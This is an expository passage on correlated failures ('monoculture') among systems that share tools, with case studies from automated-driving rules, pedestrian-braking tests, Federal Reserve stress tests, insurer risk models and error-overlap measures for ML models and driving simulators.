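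One rule concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car has clearly crossed the lane marking, is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. Multiplying by v turns this into a distance:

gap = v × 0.35 + v² / (2 × 6)

This is the formula from the merging example, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the automated car must handle any gap above 11.8 m. A maker whose car needs 13 m has to improve it, but the rule gives no credit for a car that could manage with 10 m, so different makers have a reason to end up near 11.8 m.

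The rule applies only if the other car keeps its speed after cutting in and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A separate rule requires the automated car to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, except when that car has just cut in and left less than the normal following distance. Neither rule therefore covers a driver who cuts in closely and then brakes. Makers still have a general duty to prevent foreseeable and preventable collisions, but no numerical requirement applies to this manoeuvre.

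The regulation's guidance uses an imaginary reference driver to decide which collisions count as preventable. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. If the reference driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated car should avoid it too. Several of these values come from Japanese data, but they also apply to systems approved in Germany.

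At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the reference driver needs about 21 m, measured from when the sideways movement becomes noticeable. A real driver who is looking at the mirror may need much more. The reference driver's quickness makes this test stricter because the automated car has to match it, but the same quickness made the earlier merging test easier because the simulated driver had to brake for the automated car. A developer who used the regulation's reference driver to simulate surrounding traffic would therefore introduce blind spots, since real drivers may react more slowly.

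A 2022 amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. It also added a second reference model, developed by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, so the guidance no longer depends on one description of a good driver. This model rates situations on a scale from safe to unsafe and starts braking gently before a situation becomes critical.

In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It puts more weight on each maker's own argument that its system is safe, on audits of how the maker manages safety, and on monitoring cars in use. This gives makers less of a shared numerical target to tune their systems to. But if they support their arguments with the same simulator and scenario library, they will still all miss what those tools leave out, and a regulator reading separate arguments may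 find the shared omissions harder to notice.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Many new cars brake automatically for pedestrians, and testing organizations rate these braking systems using standard mannequins. Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied the mannequin's clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body whose crash-prevention ratings carmakers take seriously.

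The team drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognize a walking person. The team tested each combination of car and clothing up to three times in each lighting condition: no street lighting and two levels of street lighting.

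The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. With the reflective strips, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed down, whatever the street lighting, and the Forester stopped in time in all but one run. With the jacket, the CR-V did not brake, while the CX-5 slowed by 53% to 62%.

Two makers' cars failed completely on the same clothing with reflective strips, which resembles what road workers and emergency crews wear. Those workers' strips are usually on bright fluorescent material, which Kidd and Spivey did not test. The standard mannequins may explain the shared failure. In the regular IIHS test, the adult and child mannequins both wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025), so a maker that tuned its software to them might never find out that it fails on reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey write that the standard requirements "may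 encourage narrow design" and recommend that testing organizations vary the clothing.

The trial does not establish this cause, however. Kidd and Spivey say the reason for the failures is unclear and suggest that the software may have seen the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. The Forester went through the same regular tests and did not have the same failures. Carrier Management reports that in the earlier IIHS night ratings, the Forester received the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V received "advanced", while IIHS did not rate the CX-5. A common test may therefore allow a blind spot without producing it in every product.

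The cars also differ in their sensors. Subaru's system judges distance with two cameras, while the other two combine a camera with radar. Two makers with similar sensors could have the same weakness whatever mannequin they tested with. The CR-V also failed to brake for plain black clothing when it had only low beams and no street lighting, so part of its trouble was darkness. To isolate the mannequin's effect, researchers would need to know what each maker trained and tested on, or compare cars from before and after a change in the mannequin's standard clothing.

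### The Federal Reserve's stress test

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession. It writes a scenario with 28 economic variables, such as unemployment and house prices, then feeds the scenario and each bank's data into 21 component models. These project the bank's capital over nine quarters. The result helps to determine how much capital the bank must hold:

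stress capital buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends

The capital ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, and the dividends are expressed as a share of the same assets.

For years the Federal Reserve published descriptions of its models and some of their equations, but withheld the full details. Its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) explains why. Banks could use the details to improve their results without reducing their risk. They could also all move into assets that do well in the models, so that one shock would hit them together. And they might copy the official models instead of developing their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which all of them miss risks particular to their own business. The notice cites a 2013 newspaper article by the banking consultant Til Schuermann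 for this last concern.

The first two concerns amount to banks exploiting the official model the way a learning algorithm exploits a simulator. Suppose two kinds of loan would both lose 6% in a severe recession, but the official model predicts 4% for the first kind and 6% for the second. A bank that moves $50 billion from the second kind to the first lowers its projected loss by $1 billion, while its true risk stays the same. If every large bank does this, they all end up with the same loans and too little capital behind them.

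Secrecy makes this harder but does not correct the model's error. A bank that already holds many loans of the first kind has too little capital against them whether or not it knows the model, and so do its competitors. Outsiders who can read the model may find the error. Banks may also work out from their yearly results some of the loan types that a secret model treats more favorably.

Full disclosure has a precedent. When the Federal Reserve sought comments on its disclosure plans in December 2017, one commenter argued that publishing a stress test had made it ineffective at the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before both nearly collapsed in 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, attributes the test's failure to a model whose parameters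 the regulator had not updated as the mortgage market changed, and to a scenario in which house prices did not fall far enough. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of leaving a published model unchanged than of the danger of publishing it.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) reversed the earlier position, proposing to publish the models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations. It also proposed to invite comments each year on the scenarios and any important changes to the models. The proposal argues that academics and analysts would help improve the models, that banks could plan their capital better, and that investors could judge banks' risks more accurately. In December 2024, banking groups had sued for more openness. In a statement included in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress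 test models and consults on transparency*, one of the parties blamed flawed secret models for erratic capital requirements and more expensive credit.

In its proposal, the Federal Reserve still wanted to record banks' portfolios before it revealed the scenarios, because banks might otherwise rearrange their business to look safer. It therefore moved the recording date from 31 December to 30 September, ahead of the publication of draft scenarios in October. Banks could also rearrange their business to suit the models, which change little from year to year. A bank that reads the model documentation in May 2027 can rearrange its loans by September for the 2028 test. It will have to guess the scenario but will know roughly how the models treat each kind of loan.

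The proposal would also slow changes to the models. The Federal Reserve would have to seek comment before any change that moved one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it adjusted its treatment of hotel loans mid-test because hotels had never been so empty. Under the proposal, it could still make small corrections of this kind without delay, but large ones would have to wait for comment.

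The board voted 6–1 in October 2025 to seek comments, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against. According to AllMind, a financial news service, he warned that disclosure would weaken the tests and might encourage banks to hold less capital. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* lists ten objections to the plan, including that it would make new risks harder to detect, weaken banks' own risk management and foster a model monoculture. Another governor, Stephen Miran, expected public scrutiny to strengthen trust and improve regulation.

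There is little evidence on whether banks copy the official models. Economists at the New York Fed compared the Fed's stress-test results with the banks' own projections and found mixed evidence that the two were converging overall, according to Finadium's *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?*. A bank can also contribute to a monoculture without ever seeing the official model, if it stops modelling its own risks. This may have reduced diversity too. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the risk-management site Risk.net, notes that earlier reforms had already relieved most banks of much of the duty to produce their own stress-test figures.

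In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) left capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so it could consider the comments first. It adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by a 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. From 2028 the buffer will be based on the average of a bank's last two stress test results. The Federal Reserve expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level.

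Barr was again the only dissenter and said the changes would significantly weaken both the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also objected, but he wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the exercise to set capital and instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. Banks would then have less reason to tune their business to the models, though supervisors would need another way to set the buffer.

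It is too early to tell who is right. The concern about gaming seems better founded, since the Federal Reserve still acts on it when timing the scenarios. Researchers could test whether publication causes a monoculture by comparing the similarity of banks' portfolios and internal models before 2026 and afterward.

### Insurers that share a risk model

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate what hurricanes, earthquakes and floods could cost them, and most buy these models from a few specialist companies. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) built an artificial industry in which they could change how many models the insurers used, since nobody can rerun history with a different number of suppliers.

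The simulated industry covers 20,000 properties in four regions. Each region suffers a catastrophe about once every 33 years on average, and each catastrophe destroys at least a quarter of the insured value there. Insurers collect premiums, pay claims and dividends, and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. They go bankrupt if they cannot pay, and new firms enter the market at random. Each firm uses one risk model to decide whether it has enough capital to accept another customer.

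All the risk models are equally inaccurate. Each underestimates the danger in a different one of the four regions and overestimates it in the other three by a factor of two. If every firm uses the same model, they are all overexposed in the same region, whereas if all four models are in use, about a quarter of the firms are overexposed in each region.

Heinrich and colleagues ran 400 simulations of 4,000 months each for each number of models, using the same sequence of catastrophes for every number. They counted the episodes in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt. They also varied the safety margin, which is the capital a firm holds as a multiple of the loss it must be able to survive.

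| Number of risk models | Margin 2, with reinsurance | Margin 2, without | Margin 1, with reinsurance | Margin 1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

In the standard case, with a margin of 2 and reinsurance, moving from one model to four reduced the number of large failures by 63%. The total number of bankruptcy episodes hardly changed. Diversity mainly reduced how many firms failed together, as the theory of correlated failures predicts when individual models are no more accurate than before.

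With four models instead of one, the industry also supported about 68 insurers rather than 52, and the insurers had about 1.5 times as much spare capital. At least 50% more properties went uninsured with a single model, because every firm was too cautious about the same three regions.

Reinsurance links firms financially, so a reinsurer's failure can bring down its customers. With two or more models in use, large failures were more frequent with reinsurance than without it. When all firms used the same model, reinsurance made large failures slightly less frequent at the higher margin and slightly more frequent at the lower one.

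The safety margin mattered more than model diversity. An industry with four models and a margin of 1 had 10,323 large failures, more than twice as many as an industry with one model and a margin of 2. In this simulation, a regulator choosing between more models and more capital would do better to double the capital. But capital is expensive, and Heinrich and colleagues did not compare the costs.

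The simulation probably overstates what a real industry would gain from additional suppliers. No two of its models underestimate the same region, whereas real suppliers learn from many of the same storm records and can miss the same danger. The earlier calculation with two simulators showed how quickly such overlap removes the benefit. Heinrich and colleagues say their results represent an entirely hypothetical world, which they did not fit to data from real insurers. Their simplified capital rule also makes bankruptcies too frequent, so the counts are useful only for comparison.

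Real insurers seem to be relying on fewer models. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys by the Bermuda Monetary Authority showing that the share of insurers and reinsurers using a single supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share using three fell from 21% to zero. Heinrich and colleagues partly blame Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, because its strict requirements for risk models encourage firms to buy them from outside. But those rules took effect only in 2016, and the share using three models had been falling since 2011, so regulation can't be the whole explanation.

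About 40% of the firms in the 2017 survey used two suppliers' models, an option that the simulation leaves out. If every simulated insurer averaged all four models, its estimate for each region would be (0.5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4, or about 1.6 times the true risk, because one model would put the risk at half its true level and the other three at double. The insurers would then all overestimate every region's risk by the same amount, which would make them turn away customers instead of going bankrupt together.

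## Measuring whether controllers share blind spots

Heinrich and colleagues could count the insurers that failed together because they put every simulated firm through the same catastrophes. Researchers can test controllers the same way, by running them all on the same scenarios and noting which ones fail in each. Most published comparisons report only average scores, which don't show whether controllers fail on the same scenarios. Counting shared failures is simple, but it is much harder to estimate how many there would be if the controllers had nothing in common.

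### Counting shared failures

The results go into a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each controller, where 1 means failure and 0 means success. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) call this a failure matrix in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Suppose two controllers each fail 100 of 1,000 scenarios, and 60 of those scenarios are the same. If the failures were independent, the second controller would fail in about a tenth of the scenarios where the first fails, so they would share about 10 failures and would almost never share as many as 60 by chance.

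To compare pairs that fail at different rates, researchers scale the excess:

excess overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of scenarios in which both controllers succeed or both fail. Excess overlap is 0 for independent controllers and 1 for controllers that fail in exactly the same scenarios. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used this measure, under the name error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people. The two controllers in the example both fail in 60 scenarios and both succeed in 860, so their observed agreement is 0.92. If they were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The observed agreement is 0.10 higher, out of a possible 0.18, so the excess overlap is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

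*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure cannot be high for two systems with very different accuracies. Suppose a main controller fails in 10% of scenarios and its backup fails in 1%, all of them scenarios where the main controller also fails. They fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet their excess overlap is just 0.17. Anyone choosing a backup should therefore also look at the raw counts.

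Error consistency also treats all failures alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended it so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. A similar change for controllers would distinguish pairs that fail in the same way from pairs that fail differently. Comparing the outputs of two controllers cannot catch failures where both fail in the same way.

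### Allowing for hard scenarios

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 scenarios are hard and 900 are easy. Each controller fails 80 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones, again 100 in total. Independent controllers would share 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 failures among the hard scenarios and 900 × (20/900)² = 0.4 among the easy ones. The 60 shared failures are therefore slightly fewer than the roughly 64 expected. They are also the fewest possible, since two sets of 80 drawn from the same 100 scenarios must have at least 60 in common. The excess overlap drops from 0.56 to −0.125, although the controllers and their failures are the same as before.

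The two baselines serve different purposes. A manufacturer who wants to know how much the backup helps should compare 60 with 10, because the backup fails 60% of the time when the main controller fails, whatever the cause. Comparing 60 with 64 helps find the cause. It shows that uneven difficulty, the θ of Eckhardt and Lee's theory, is enough to explain the overlap without any further link between the two controllers.

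Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that every measurement of monoculture depends on two choices by the analyst: the baseline, and which models and test items to include. They reanalysed two collections of answers by language models in which earlier studies had found strongly correlated errors. One covers 72 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the other 451 models and 11,994 questions. Their baseline gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty:

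P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢ × abilityⱼ + dᵢ)

Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The models looked strongly correlated when Jo and colleagues gave all items the same dᵢ, but most of the correlation disappeared when they let dᵢ vary, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

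An analyst can include too many kinds of difficulty in the baseline. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of shared failures, some baseline makes the models look independent. With two controllers, for example, an analyst could sort the scenarios into four groups, according to whether both controllers fail, only the first, only the second, or neither. Within each group the outcome is certain, so no correlation remains to explain. Anyone using such a flexible baseline would never detect monoculture. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of difficulty the baseline may include.

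The choice of models affects the measured correlation because analysts usually estimate how hard each case is from those same models' failures. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them were random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. When the team analysed the random forests alone, their errors looked uncorrelated, because the baseline counted cases that random forests tend to get wrong as hard cases. The correlation appeared only after the team added other kinds of model.

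In an extreme example from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), each small language model repeatedly made rough numerical estimates for the same questions. Across questions, the errors in a model's repeated answers had a typical correlation of 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the data set. Within a single question and run, the correlation was practically zero. An analyst who judges difficulty only by copies of one model would therefore conclude that the copies are independent, even though they share every bias.

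### Hard because of the world or because of the simulator

Controllers from a single simulator can mislead an analyst in the same way. An analyst with data only from the controllers in the merging example would classify tight merges as hard and conclude that the teams shared no blind spot. Toups and colleagues do not correct for hardness at all, arguing that what is hard for one group of models may be easy for another, or for people. They had no trouble labelling photographs of faces whose expressions three commercial systems had all misread.

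A better solution is to estimate difficulty from outsiders, such as controllers from other simulators, hand-written controllers or human drivers. Suppose outsiders with similar overall failure rates fail only 5 of the 100 hard scenarios. Those scenarios are hard mainly because of something the original pair has in common, and the shared simulator is a likely cause. If the outsiders also fail about 80, the scenarios may be hard for any controller, or all the simulators may contain the same error. If human drivers handle them easily, the second explanation is more likely but not proven, because people may just drive better.

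### Overlap among separately trained models

Most large measurements of overlap concern classifiers and language models. Toups and colleagues used a three-year record of commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems attempted each task. Some of their results, with the rate that independence would give, are:

| Task and data set | Error rates of the three systems (%) | All three wrong if independent (%) | All three wrong, observed (%) |
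|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28.3, 34.3, 38.8 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7, 25.9, 47.2 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Positive or negative reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0, 15.1, 18.1 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9, 2.5, 8.1 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

All three systems failed together between 4 and 260 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The ratio is largest for the most accurate systems, partly because multiplying three small error rates gives a tiny expected rate. In many of the data sets, about half of the best system's errors were also made by both of the others.

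Improvements corrected these shared errors less often than other errors. When a company improved its system from one year to the next, about 10% of the errors it corrected were on items that both other systems had also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. In one case, Amazon's system corrected 303 errors, none of them shared by both competitors. The earlier calculation with a shared simulator gave a similar result.

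The record does not show why the systems failed together, and shared software is only one possible reason. Toups and colleagues also compared board-certified dermatologists with models that diagnose skin conditions, and found that the dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same cases even more than the models did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a shared component. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Among 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection, of 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

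The team then compared pairs of models that shared a developer or a basic architecture with pairs that did not. In the larger collection, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and a shared architecture added 7.6. For pairs of average accuracy that shared neither, the rate was still about 40%. Most of the agreement therefore came from something common to nearly all the models, perhaps similar training data or wrong answers that are tempting to any reader. More accurate models also made more similar errors, as Goel and colleagues found with their own measure.

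These comparisons are observational. Companies did not adopt architectures at random, and models from one developer have much else in common. The baseline also ignores differences between questions. Nikhil Garg, who worked on this study, and two other researchers later showed how much such a baseline can exaggerate. Even so, Jo and colleagues found that some structure in the larger collection survived their correction, with the models falling into two clusters that matched who had made them rather than the subjects they were good at. In the smaller collection, they could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or too similar for the method to detect a monoculture.

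Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, directly accounted for wrong answers that tempt many models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match. The excess overlap still averaged about 0.14. However, their baseline uses each model's overall error rate to estimate how often it errs, so questions that are hard for every model may explain part of the excess.

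Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict overlap without knowing how developers built their models. They took two models' answers to open-ended prompts and compressed them together, which saves more space when the texts have similar patterns. After they corrected for how often each character occurs, the least similar pairs had an excess overlap of 0.086 on the benchmarks, and the most similar had 0.167. No one has tested whether a team of dissimilar models would be more reliable.

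A high correlation can also come from the way a study defines an error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. But Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every model. If one forecaster always answers 30% and another always answers 60%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, because both errors change only with the outcome.

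Events that nobody could have foreseen therefore account for some of the 0.77. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from separate research, which may have used more predictable questions. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a more convincing sign of a shared error.

### Testing in several simulators

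Engineers can also look for a simulator's errors by running one controller through the same scenario in several simulators. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such a group digital siblings. They tested neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using BeamNG, which models the car as a flexible body, and Udacity, which models it as rigid. A search program generated difficult roads in each simulator. The team ran each simulator's roads in the other one and grouped the roads by their number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, the team multiplied the failure rate in BeamNG by the failure rate in Udacity.

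Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates removes failures that only one simulator shows. On one group of roads with three turns, a network never failed in BeamNG but failed in Udacity, so the product was zero. To check such predictions, the team used a third simulator, Donkey, which closely models a real electric car at 1:16 scale. The network did not fail on those roads in Donkey either. For four of the six versions of the networks, the product matched the failure rates in Donkey better than either simulator did alone. In the clearest case, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity.

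*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, a program that compares simulators while it searches for failures. MultiSim alters the angles and lengths of road segments and runs every new road in two simulators. It favours roads that differ from those it has already tried and on which the car strays far from the centre of the lane, by similar distances, in both simulators. The car fails if it strays more than 2.2 m from the centre. Sorokin and colleagues then ran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator, and called a failure valid only if it happened every time.

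Averaged over three lane-keeping networks, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. About half of the failures found in a single simulator did not recur in the others. The comparison favours MultiSim somewhat, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single simulator had to recur in two.

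The results depended heavily on which simulators the team combined. For the DAVE-2 network, 99% of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey were valid, compared with 55% of those found with BeamNG and Udacity. For another network, TCP, the figures were about 26% and 80%. The third simulator, used to confirm the failures, was also not fully independent. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine, so for both pairs the confirming simulator shared an engine with one that had found the failures.

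Requiring simulators to agree reduces false alarms, but blind spots come from failures that tests miss. Suppose a controller has 100 real failures, and each of two simulators shows 80 of them. If the simulators miss failures independently, 64 appear in both, 32 in only one, and 4 in neither. A team that accepts only failures that appear in both will discard the 32 real failures that appear in only one. If both simulators miss the same 20, they will agree on all of the other 80, and the results will give no sign that 20 are missing.

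A disagreement between simulators is therefore a reason to test the real machine for a blind spot. Sorokin and colleagues built a version of their search that looks for disagreements, and mention that engineers could use it to investigate what causes them. But only field data or a physical test can reveal a failure that all the simulators miss, and even these cover only the situations the machine encounters.

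### An experiment to isolate the simulator's effect

None of this research compares separate teams that shared a simulator with teams that did not. An experiment could do so as follows. Twelve teams each build a controller for the same task, without conferring. The organizers assign them by lot to four simulators, three teams to each, then run all 12 controllers on the same 1,000 scenarios in an environment that no team has used. There are 66 pairs of controllers, of which 12 shared a simulator and 54 did not. The quantity of interest is

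effect of sharing = average excess overlap of pairs that shared − average excess overlap of pairs that did not

Scenarios that are hard for everyone raise the average number of shared failures both for pairs of controllers that shared a simulator and for pairs that didn't. Subtracting one average from the other removes most of this effect without requiring an estimate of each scenario's difficulty. Suppose every controller fails 100 of 1,000 scenarios, pairs that shared a simulator have 60 failures in common, and other pairs have 25. If failures were independent, pairs would have about 10 in common. The shared simulator then accounts for 35 of the 60. Hard scenarios, or habits and simplifications common to all the teams, account for the other pairs' 15 shared failures above the expected 10. If the other pairs also had 60 failures in common, giving teams different simulators would not have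 reduced the overlap.

Assigning simulators by lot is necessary because teams that choose the same simulator may also resemble each other in training, budget or taste. The organizers should give the teams using each simulator a similar mix of methods, so that a preference for one learning algorithm does not look like an effect of the simulator. They should also report failure rates, since a poor simulator may make its teams' controllers fail more often everywhere. They should treat the results as evidence from 12 teams rather than 66 separate pairs, because each controller appears in 11 pairs. Tieman and Markou handled the same problem by resampling models instead of pairs to calculate their margins of error.

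The test scenarios must not favour any controller. *AdvSim* (2021) generated difficult traffic for four driving systems, and each system strayed furthest from the human driver's path in the traffic designed against it. One system's distance from that path was 6.63 in scenarios designed against it and between 5.11 and 5.19 in those designed against the others. If organizers find scenarios by attacking one team's controller, they will therefore underestimate how often the others fail.

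The hardest decision is where to run the final test. Another simulator would be quick, but it might share an error with all four that the teams trained in. A physical test would avoid this but take much longer. With a small robot and two minutes per run, 12,000 runs would take 400 hours and still produce too few rare failures to study. If each controller failed once in 100 scenarios, 1,000 scenarios would produce about ten failures per controller, and independent controllers would usually share none. A sensible compromise might be to count overlaps in a separate simulator, then repeat a random sample of scenarios on the real machine, including some in which every controller had succeeded.

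Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Lei and colleagues' comparison of physics engines involved only one team and reported averages. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight driving systems from three research communities on the same scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Their main results are also averages, and several of the systems were built for CARLA. A planner from the nuPlan community needed a conversion layer to run there, so a low score could reflect the conversion as much as its training.

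*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight driving systems all failed in at least two types of scenario when they had to switch from waiting cautiously to moving ahead. This shared kind of failure does not establish that the systems fail in the same scenarios more often than chance or scenario difficulty would explain.

Existing benchmarks could provide a first estimate with little extra work. Hagedorn and colleagues ran 13 planners on the same nuPlan scenes among cars simulated with IDM and SMART, so anyone with the results for each scene could calculate how often each pair of planners failed in the same scene. Comparing planners that trained among the same simulated drivers with planners that did not would still be observational, because their developers chose their own tools.

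## Reducing shared blind spots, and what that costs

Nobody has measured how much of the overlap between controllers' failures comes from shared simulators. Developers and regulators therefore have to weigh an uncertain risk against the obvious benefits of sharing simulators, and some remedies reduce those benefits more than others.

### What developers gain from common tools

Shared tools save money. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a controller for a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of practice interactions, which would take months of continuous operation on a real robot. Few small laboratories could afford that or write a good physics engine of their own.

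Shared tools also make results comparable, which helps researchers find errors in the tools. Hagedorn and colleagues could rerun 13 planners from different teams because all 13 worked in nuPlan. If each team had tested its planner in a private simulator, nobody could have seen that IDM traffic makes stopping behind another car look easier.

An error in a shared simulator can be fixed once for everyone. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying cans to a threshold in PhysX, and a corrected release would fix the problem for every user who installed it. If five teams each built a private engine, each engine would have its own errors and fewer people looking for them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, see a similar advantage in hiring. If all employers use one algorithm, unfair outcomes come from a single ranking, which may make discrimination easier to detect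 and remove.

Some systems need their controllers to agree. Grid operators want every plant to ride through a fault, and two aircraft on a collision course need compatible advice. But agreement helps only if the shared judgement is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models that saw an estimate of this value, and the rest traded at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models.

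The team then showed every language model the same comments, which all said that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on the lower figure. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error in markets with only random traders. The increase partly reflects the models following that instruction. Each market contained only one kind of language model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have done better.

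### Fewer failures or fewer double failures

Suppose an industry can pay for one good simulator or two ordinary ones. The good one mismodels 0.5% of situations, and both teams use it. As before, a controller fails half the time in mismodelled situations and once in 1,000 elsewhere. Then

P(one fails) = 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.001 = 0.0035

P(both fail) = 0.005 × 0.5² + 0.995 × 0.001² = 0.00125

The ordinary simulators each mismodel 1% of situations, with no overlap. If each team uses a different one, the probability of an individual failure is 0.0060 and the probability of a double failure is 0.000011, as calculated earlier. Sharing the good simulator therefore leads to 42% fewer individual failures but over 100 times as many double failures.

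Which is better depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. Count the harm from one failure as 1 and the harm from a double failure as h. Then

expected harm = 2 × [P(one fails) − P(both fail)] + h × P(both fail)

The first term covers situations in which exactly one of the two controllers fails. Per 1,000 situations, the expected harm is:

| h | Example | One good shared simulator | Two ordinary separate simulators |
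|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cars that collide once if either fails | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| 2 | Two robots that each need a repair after failing | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | Break-even point | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 20 | Two power plants whose joint loss causes a blackout | 29.5 | 12.2 |

The shared simulator is better as long as a double failure does less than about six times the harm of a single one. Having a backup strongly favors separate simulators, because a single failure may then do no harm at all. A shared simulator would have to mismodel only one situation in 25,000 to cause as few double failures as the two separate ones.

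This calculation assumes that the two ordinary simulators never make the same error. If each simulator also mismodels half of the situations that the other gets wrong, the probability of a double failure rises to 0.0013. The industry would then have about as many double failures as with the good shared simulator, and 71% more individual failures. Anyone who pays for a second simulator therefore needs some evidence that its errors differ from those of the first.

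The same conflict arises when AI agents pass work to each other. An error spreads if one agent makes it and the next accepts it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that more reliable agents make fewer errors, but that agents built on the same model are less able to correct each other. Replacing two mediocre models with one good one can therefore raise or lower the number of errors that get through.

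### Several engines and varied counterparts

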